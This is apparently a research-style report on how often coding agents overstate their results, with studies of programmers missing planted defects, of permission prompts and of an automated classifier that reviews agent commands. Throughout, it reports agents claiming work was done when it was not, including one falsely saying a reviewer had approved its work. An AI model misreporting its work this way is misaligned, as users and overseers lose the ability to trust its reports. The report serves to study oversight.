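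For one collection, the researchers started from 1,221 of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had found, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Agents sometimes go along with a user who is wrong, so two of the researchers also compared each claim with the log. They classified 339 claims and left 56 unclassified because the log was inconclusive.

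For the other collection, they chose 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, whether or not the user had objected, which gave them 435 usable reports. They counted a claim as unsupported if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established, but not merely because it lacked a test. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unsupported claim. Of those 162, 100 contained two or more, so a user who finds one has good reason to look for another.

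An unsupported claim can still be true, because an agent that reports a bug's cause without isolating it may have guessed correctly. Some of the errors were also small, such as a report that said a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button.

This helps to explain why *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions by the AI research lab Transluce, gives a much lower figure. It found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent of sessions, including cases in which an agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. The 37 percent is a better guide to how often a report contains any unsupported statement, and the 2 percent to how often it contains a serious one.

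Neither figure necessarily applies to programmers in general. SWE-chat covers developers who installed a particular logging tool and worked in public repositories. Baumann and colleagues note that about 16 percent of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository and about 69 percent from one agent, Claude Code. When a user abandons an agent's work entirely, the session never enters the dataset, so the worst failures are probably underrepresented. Tang and colleagues' logs end in April 2026, so the admitted claims in them come from older models than those in use now.

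### Three ways to overstate success

Of the 339 admitted claims, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Smaller shares misreported a number, action or check (13.3 percent), offered a technical explanation that was wrong or unproven (12.4 percent), or credited real work to the wrong file or version (8.3 percent). A few claims fell into more than one group. Yang and colleagues divided the overstatements into three types.

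| Type of overstatement | Share of all 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: part of the required work is missing | 32.4% | The agent changed one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes |
| Conditions: the program fails in a situation the agent said it would handle | 20.9% | The agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 |
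| Intermediate results: a real but limited success serves as proof of the final effect | 16.5% | A plugin started in a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent said it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it |

The web shop agent treated an intermediate result as proof when it concluded from "all tests pass" that "discount codes now work". The best check depends on the type of unsupported report. Comparing the result with the original request can reveal missing work, but to find out whether the program handles a situation as promised, a user has to try that situation. In the plugin example, the user had to start the real program.

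### "Done", with the pull request unchanged

Most of these claims accompanied real work. In case r6748, the user wanted an agent to update an outside contributor's pull request, which conflicted with the project's code. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result to the project's repository, and reported "Done."

The pull request had not changed because it took its code from the contributor's own copy of the project, known as a fork, and the agent had uploaded the merged code to the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried again under a different branch name, which also changed nothing, before it found the mistake. It then uploaded the code to the fork and confirmed that the pull request contained it and was ready to merge.

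The passing tests and the push made "Done" easier to believe, and to some extent they should have. For the task to be done, the merged code had to work and had to reach the pull request. Suppose the user at first gives the code an 80 percent chance of working and a 90 percent chance of reaching the pull request, which makes the chance of both 72 percent. If the passing tests raise the first figure to 98 percent, the chance of both rises to about 88 percent.

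But about 10 of the remaining 12 percentage points are cases where the code works but is in the wrong place, which the tests could not detect. These figures are invented, but true details generally reduce only the risk they bear on, so a user who reads them as support for the whole conclusion becomes too confident. The most useful next check is one that the report's details do not cover, which here meant looking at the pull request.

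Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live version of a program was "deployed and healthy". The agent had run a health check, but it tested the older version, which was still running.

Confident wording can make an unsupported completion report more persuasive, at least to AI models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) asked five models to judge whether agents had completed simulated customer-service tasks. The models could read the whole conversation, including the results of the agent's actions. When the agent used words such as "successfully", they rated the task 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not it had succeeded. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and people may react differently.

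Advani also found some evidence that agents overclaim less when the other party can check. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and operate the system. The idea of mutual momentum relies on this kind of link between user and agent, but the evidence comes from a single type of task that may differ in other ways. The comparison is also based on whether the customer could check, and a hurried user may be able to check without doing so.

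### What a false report costs once the user objects

Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a claim the agent later admitted was wrong, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raised these averages; the medians were 3 turns and 5.57 minutes. The longest tenth of cases each took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover the agent's responses and commands. They leave out the gaps before the user's next message, when the user would have been reading, testing or typing, so they do not measure human labour. But they include some work that would have been necessary even after an honest report. In r6748, the agent would have had to push the code to the fork either way. The false report added the effort of finding the problem and the risk that the user would act on it in the meantime.

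Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 percent of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Broken software is annoying even when the agent describes it honestly, so the false reports may account for only part of the difference.

These cases are also the less harmful ones, because the user caught the problem while the agent was still at hand. In Lijo's model, they correspond to the cost of repairing a defect found now, not the much larger cost of one that escapes. Tang and colleagues found that 90.50 percent of all the episodes they studied led only to lost effort and trust, with no damage to the system, but that figure also depends on developers who noticed the problem and objected.

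### Comparing a report with the log

Users rarely have time to read a whole log, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to read it for them. FaithDetector splits a report into claims, searches the log for evidence on each one, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. Their list of common errors guides the search. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

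In a test on 2,356 claims from the randomly chosen reports, FaithDetector found 86.98 percent of the unsupported claims, and the plain request found 59.71 percent. When FaithDetector flagged a claim as unsupported, it was right 90.93 percent of the time, compared with 78.75 percent for the plain request. These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unsupported.

| Method | Unsupported claims missed | False alarms |
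|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | about 63 | about 42 |
| Plain request | about 195 | about 78 |

In one false alarm, an agent claimed that installing some software had created a certain file. Installation normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

The comparison may overstate FaithDetector's advantage. The same team wrote the detector's list of errors and decided which claims were unsupported, so the detector may miss the same unsupported claims that the team missed. The plain request also did not tell the model to examine every claim, and a more thorough request might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that a user who asks a model to check a report should have it go through the claims one by one.

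A report can match the log and still give a false impression of the work. In *AgentSWE*, where coding agents built other agents, 11 of the builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases that the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. A report of the high score would have been true, so a tool like FaithDetector would have had nothing to flag. The user therefore has to verify the work as well as compare the report with the log.

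### Which reports deserve more trust

Users without such a tool can still trust an agent's admission that it did not finish more than a claim that it did. In the *AgentSWE* audit of final reports, the record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted falling short. Chance alone would produce such a split only about 1.6 percent of the time. But with just 21 admissions, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as about 13 percent.

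Part of the difference is to be expected, because an agent that admits it did not finish usually makes fewer claims that could be false. The 31 completion claims that the auditors did not find contradicted were not necessarily correct, since the auditors counted a contradiction only when the agent's own records showed it. Failing the hidden cases was not enough. Six of the nine contradicted reports came from tasks in which the agent had to build a new agent from scratch. In four of those six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required files, but that program differed from every version it had run.

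### Whether users let these claims pass

Users probably left many unsupported claims unchallenged, judging from the two studies of real sessions. Tang and colleagues found about 18 episodes of misreporting per 100 sessions, and the developer had objected to all of them. Yang and colleagues found an unsupported claim in 37 of every 100 reports, even though they examined only one report per session and most sessions contain several replies from the agent. The comparison is loose because the studies used different standards and their sessions only partly overlapped. Some of the claims were also too minor to be worth an objection.

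In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, users interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of their prompts. They kept 55.9 percent of the agent's lines when they shared the writing with it, but 65.0 percent when the agent wrote nearly all of the final code. Either the agent's work was better in those sessions or the users examined it less closely.

In security scans, code written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many flagged weaknesses per line as jointly written code, which is some evidence that closer examination helps. The evidence is crude, though, because a third of all the flags concerned a single setting in automated workflows, and users may hand over different kinds of work when they let the agent write everything.

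Users may also check a claim without challenging it. They may notice an error and fix it without telling the agent, or test the work carefully and still miss the defect, and the logs record neither. A follow-up study could ask the users who received the 162 reports with unsupported claims what they had checked, but people quickly forget the details of a routine session. Researchers can get a clearer answer by planting a known defect in an agent's work and watching what programmers do before they accept it.

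## An experiment with 36 programmers and hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues planted known defects in an agent's code and recorded what 36 programmers did before accepting it. Their experiment studies the user's side of mutual momentum. It cannot show how often real agents make mistakes or stop too early, because the researchers chose in advance which of the agent's first attempts would be wrong. It does cover part of the agent's effect on the user, because some of the faulty code came with passing checks, as the shop owner's did.

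### From interviews to planted defects

The experiment grew out of the researchers' 12 interviews, in which people described checking AI output less when they were rushed or when the AI had been doing well. They often decided whether to look further based on whether the result visibly worked, and they said a failure could "snap" them back into paying attention. The interviewer had read them a description of people who carry on without much checking and asked whether it matched their experience, which made it easy to agree. The interviews are therefore more useful for suggesting ideas to test than for showing how common the habit is.

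The 36 programmers were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges. The agent wrote code directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. The code had to pass a set of supplied checks before they could hand it over, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

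The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, contained a silent defect for another and visibly failed for the third. The silent defects passed the supplied checks, while the visible failures did not and had a comment pointing to the problem. The order of these outcomes varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

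Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as running an example or reading the code.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

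A programmer who reruns a passing example five times and feels sure of the result has plenty of the first two and none of the third.

### Where the checking broke down

Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 had a usable outcome. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of those, or 39 percent. The table shows how far the tasks got through the steps that would normally lead to a repair.

| Step | Tasks that reached it | Failures that ended there |
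|---|---|---|
| Got the supplied checks to pass | 71 | 6 |
| Did some further checking | 65 | 23 |
| Examined a risk in the requirements | 40 | 5 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 |
| Resolved it | 26 | |

Participants resolved the other two defects in a different way, including at least one defect that they resolved by reading and editing the code directly. The counts for the middle steps depend on how the researchers classified participants' actions. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first in 75 percent of cases.

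Participants did extra checking in 37 of the 43 failures. In 23 of those, the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. The failures therefore came mainly from what participants checked.

The task of adding up members' charges shows why a generic check can be useless. The program was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. Suppose a member has an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20. The correct total is $50, and the faulty code also gives $50, however often someone runs it. This test checks only that the code ignores cancelled charges, which it does correctly. A test with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would expose the defect, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $50.

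To choose the second test, a programmer has to ask what could be wrong with the code. Programmers tend not to ask this, even when they test their own work. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review, reports that testers design and run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure. In the experiment, one participant ran the available tests and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements mentioned them, so they tried a mix and found the defect.

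The six defects varied greatly in difficulty.

| Task | Fault in the agent's code | Resolved | Mean confidence | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
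| Build a waiting list | Kept the first request in the file instead of the earliest by time | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Resolution rates for the six defects ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall 39 percent is a poor estimate for defects in general. A different six could easily have produced 20 or 60 percent. The range also fits the idea that people find a defect when the requirements suggest the right test. A programmer who reads about refunds in the brief would probably think to try one, but a programmer who reads about overlapping classes is less likely to think of testing a class that starts at the exact minute another ends.

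Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

More experienced developers may still take the same shortcut. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, partly because they found agents' code hard to review. The developers also set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it, which the experiment left little room for. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

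The experiment's low stakes are a reasonable objection to its results. Defects had no consequences for the participants, and under the decision rule for checking, a user with nothing to lose should check little. One participant said they would check a high-stakes task more, but that these tasks "felt low stakes." The low stakes probably explain some of the generic checks. But someone who knowingly does a quick check should be unsure of the result, and most of the participants who missed a defect were not unsure.

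### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants' confidence was therefore almost no help in telling whether they had resolved the defect.

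*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports a similar disconnect in a survey of scientists. Their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported, but it rose with their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. Only 3 percent of the scientists' accounts mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned review by another person.

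Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for silent defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Comparing different people was less useful because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more. "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" may therefore be a better question for a user than "Am I sure?" However, participants gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

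Tasks with a resolved defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for those with a missed one. Anyone who finds a defect must also repair it and test the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the missed defects. Across the six tasks, longer times were not associated with higher resolution rates, and the charges task took the least time and had the highest rate.

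Participants spent about 62 percent of the time without typing when they resolved the defect and 43 percent when they missed it. Multiplying these shares by the average task times gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing in the successful tasks and 2.5 in the others, while typing time differed by less than a minute. Most of the extra time therefore went to something other than typing, which may have included reading and thinking but also waiting while the agent made a repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate successes from failures.

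### Judging a condition that an AI wrote

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that can separate judging from fixing, because participants did not have to repair anything. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and automated tests rely on such conditions. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was right, assuming that the function itself was correct.

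The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but recognised only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. The gap was largest for a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion for this function wrongly failed if the first list contained a duplicate. Ninety-two percent of the programmers who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct, but only 10 percent of those who saw the faulty one noticed the error.

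Recognising an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and wrongly accepting one took 97. Catching an error took about 27 percent longer even without a repair, compared with 86 percent longer in the experiment with 36 programmers. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a rough one suggests that closer examination and repair both contributed to the 10.8 minutes.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak performance on incorrect assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or finding a fault may be harder than confirming that there is none. The measures from the vigilance experiments help here, because the programmers answered the same narrow question many times. If flagging an incorrect assertion counts as a hit (49 percent) and flagging a correct one as a false alarm (26 percent), then

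d' = z(0.49) − z(0.26) ≈ 0.62

c = −(z(0.49) + z(0.26))/2 ≈ 0.33.

The positive c means that the programmers leaned towards judging that nothing was wrong, but their low d' was the larger problem. With the same d' and no leaning, they would have judged about 62 percent of both kinds of assertion correctly, almost exactly their actual average. The leaning hardly changed the number of mistakes, but it made more of them missed errors. These figures pool all the programmers and assertions, so they are only a rough summary. They also cannot show whether the programmers leaned that way because they trusted the AI, since no group judged assertions written by humans.

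Ten other programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each. When they judged an assertion wrong, they usually worked through an example on which it failed, but in most of those cases they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. They were less likely to look for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed fine. Of the 11 mistaken judgments, 7 involved intuition, such as a feeling that the assertion sounded right.

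Plain-language comments on the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of the condition led to less accurate judgments than exact comments. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. A vague but true sentence in a completion report could have the same effect, though the experiment did not test such reports. The AI models that wrote the assertions are now old, and newer ones may make different mistakes, but there is no obvious reason people would be better at spotting them.

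This result matters for users who rely on an agent's tests, because they have to judge whether the tests demand the right behaviour. It also makes it less likely that the 36 programmers were overconfident only because their six tasks were unusual. Neither general experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy with the assertions, whereas the more skilled of the 36 programmers resolved more defects. Their advantage may have come from devising tests and making repairs, which the assertion task did not require.

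*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, in which people checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. With so few participants, the studies could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

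### What changed after participants saw their results

The 36 programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). They did extra checking in about 92 percent of tasks in the first round and 91 percent in the second. But they produced evidence of the defect in 57 percent of tasks, up from 42 percent, and recognised the defect in 54 percent, up from 31 percent. Only the increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant.

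Seeing the results is a plausible cause, but every participant saw them, so there was no comparison group. By the second round, participants had also practiced with the agent and the editor on three tasks. Some may have learned more about the experiment than about agents. One participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions." Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

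*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for a different kind of decision. People answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI model and could then change their answers. Some had a model that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, so they did not learn whether to trust their model.

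These participants were deciding whether to believe an argument, which they could not test by running a program. Still, the result supports the view that feedback helped the 36 programmers. It also suggests that their improvement would be hard to reproduce at work, where users rarely get a list of the defects in the last three results and may never learn about a silent defect.

### Short-lived alertness after a failure

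The interviewees' remark that a failure could make them attentive again led to the experiment's most striking result. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would fit the pattern of complacency after reliable performance, with a single success enough to restore the complacency.

The evidence is much weaker than the contrast suggests. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who did the tasks in the same order in both rounds. The silent defect was always in their last task of a round, when they may have been tired or eager to finish. The difference remained significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.020) and when they compared people instead of tasks (p = 0.046). But it was one of many exploratory comparisons, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

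The result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation. Participants resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure raises alertness and the effect then wears off, the rate should rise above 39 percent and fall back to about that level. The rise to 50 percent is small enough to be chance, and the fall to 9 percent ends far below 39. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives a rate of 40 percent for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 resolved defects, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the group with a correct task in between, that group's rate was 18 percent instead of 9.

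A driving experiment offers some independent support. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulator with an automated car and let them watch videos while it drove. On one drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers who experienced this early in the drive immediately paid more attention to the road, but their attention fell just as quickly when the car drove normally again. By the end, they were watching the road no more than at the beginning. Their stated trust in the car also recovered, but more gradually.

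A swerve is visible while it happens, so drivers look up partly in reaction to it. The drivers did not face a later, hidden fault, so the experiment shows that extra monitoring fades, but not that people miss more faults as a result. A better test for programmers would vary the number of correct tasks after a visible failure, from none to perhaps five, include many more people, and place the silent defect in different positions.

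If users relax after one success, they are giving it too much weight. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be good, failing on 5 percent of tasks, or poor, failing on 30 percent. The expected failure rate is 17.5 percent. One failure makes the poor agent much more likely and raises the expected rate to about 26 percent. One correct result after that lowers it only to about 25 percent, because even the poor agent succeeds on most tasks. In the experiment, as at work, the user often knew only that the checks had passed, which did not guarantee that the result was correct.

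## Approving an agent's commands: a test with 1,053 people

The 36 programmers judged code that an agent had already written, whereas users answer permission prompts while the agent is still working. Each prompt lets the user stop a harmful action but delays the task. Research on these prompts is mainly about the user's side of mutual momentum, although the largest experiment also compared users with an automated reviewer.

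Most of the data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which the program stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users in manual mode cannot start a large task and walk away.

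### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

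The approval rate alone does not prove this. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 30 of the requests are for actions the user does not want. A user who reads every prompt and refuses those 30 approves 97 percent. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only about one of the unwanted actions. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, because newer models may have made fewer bad requests.

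The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because even a very attentive user would probably reject plans more often than commands. A plan contains several decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them or because they have a better idea. A command is usually a small step in work the user has already requested.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that many don't want to review commands. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off all prompts or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Some of these users may have had good reasons, such as working in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage.

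Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. Respondents could choose several answers. Of the group, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In separate interviews, one person complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

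Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to take the same care with its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the others was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 versus 43 percent), and heavier use of agents did not explain that difference.

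Still, users may click quickly through routine commands and slow down for dangerous ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If they do, a 97 percent approval rate could be harmless. To find out, researchers have to show people a dangerous command while they work.

### One dangerous command in a long session

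Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor. They worked on a coding project set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

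Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The decline resembles Mackworth's vigilance decrement, and habituation would also produce it. Anthropic did not publish how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we cannot tell from the result whether they stopped noticing danger or became less willing to object. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached the most prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between people rather than a change during the session.

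The artificial project probably made testers less careful, because they had no files of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6 percent figure may therefore be too low for developers working on their own computers. But the low stakes do not explain the decline, because the stakes were low from the beginning.

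People refused far more bad requests in two experiments where such requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests involving email, documents and procurement. The table shows the results for people who answered an ordinary prompt for each action.

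| Experiment | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |

This pattern fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but rarity was not the only difference. Judging requests was the main task in the two smaller experiments, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. The bad requests also differed, because Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as bad, including a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of the people in the table's group approved.

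Some prompts also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can execute any code in that file. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the file contains raw invoice data, and the user had said to send only totals.

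Hossain and colleagues tested whether more detailed prompts help people reject unsafe requests. One group saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and the history of the file, with a sentence connecting them. This group approved 24.2 percent of the unsafe requests, compared with 55.0 percent for the group with ordinary prompts. It also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8 versus 91.7 percent), and the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. At 100 prompts a day, that would add up to about 55 minutes instead of 27. Detailed prompts are therefore more practical for a few important decisions than for every command.

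### What an automated reviewer caught

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. As of March, the classifier reviewed actions such as shell commands and web requests, but not file reads and edits inside the project folder. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. A user who reads an agent's confident completion report does not have this safeguard.

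If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused. The remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

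| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 / 1,053). Both missed 110, only slightly more than expected by chance.

Even so, the testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's decisions, they would still have stopped only about 16 of the commands it allowed, because they refused so few commands overall.

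Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so it is unclear how well the 89 percent figure applies to other commands. If there were ten, each shown to about 105 testers, and the classifier always missed one of them, that command would account for nearly all of the 116 misses. The experiment would then have tested the classifier on only ten dangerous commands, even though 1,053 people took part.

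A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent on this test, so the classifier's false alarms matter too. In the March evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could have been from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

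In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Sometimes it did so because the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. A careless click could therefore weaken the automated check as well as the user's own review, and the two could fail together more often than they did in the experiment.

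### The decision to make automated review the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It has since extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans. Users can still choose manual mode.

The experiment supports this decision for users who approve almost everything, and the case is even stronger for those who had switched the prompts off, because they had no check at all. Yan's experiment also gives a reason to let the classifier block actions itself. In one group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Seeing fewer prompts did not make these participants more careful. They refused 53.9 percent of the seven, compared with 59.6 percent for people who had to approve every action.

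Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode or report how often the system flagged sessions of each kind. If, hypothetically, it flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, such actions would occur in more auto mode sessions (72 per 100,000) than manual sessions (63 per 100,000).

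Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to leave the agent working for hours. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

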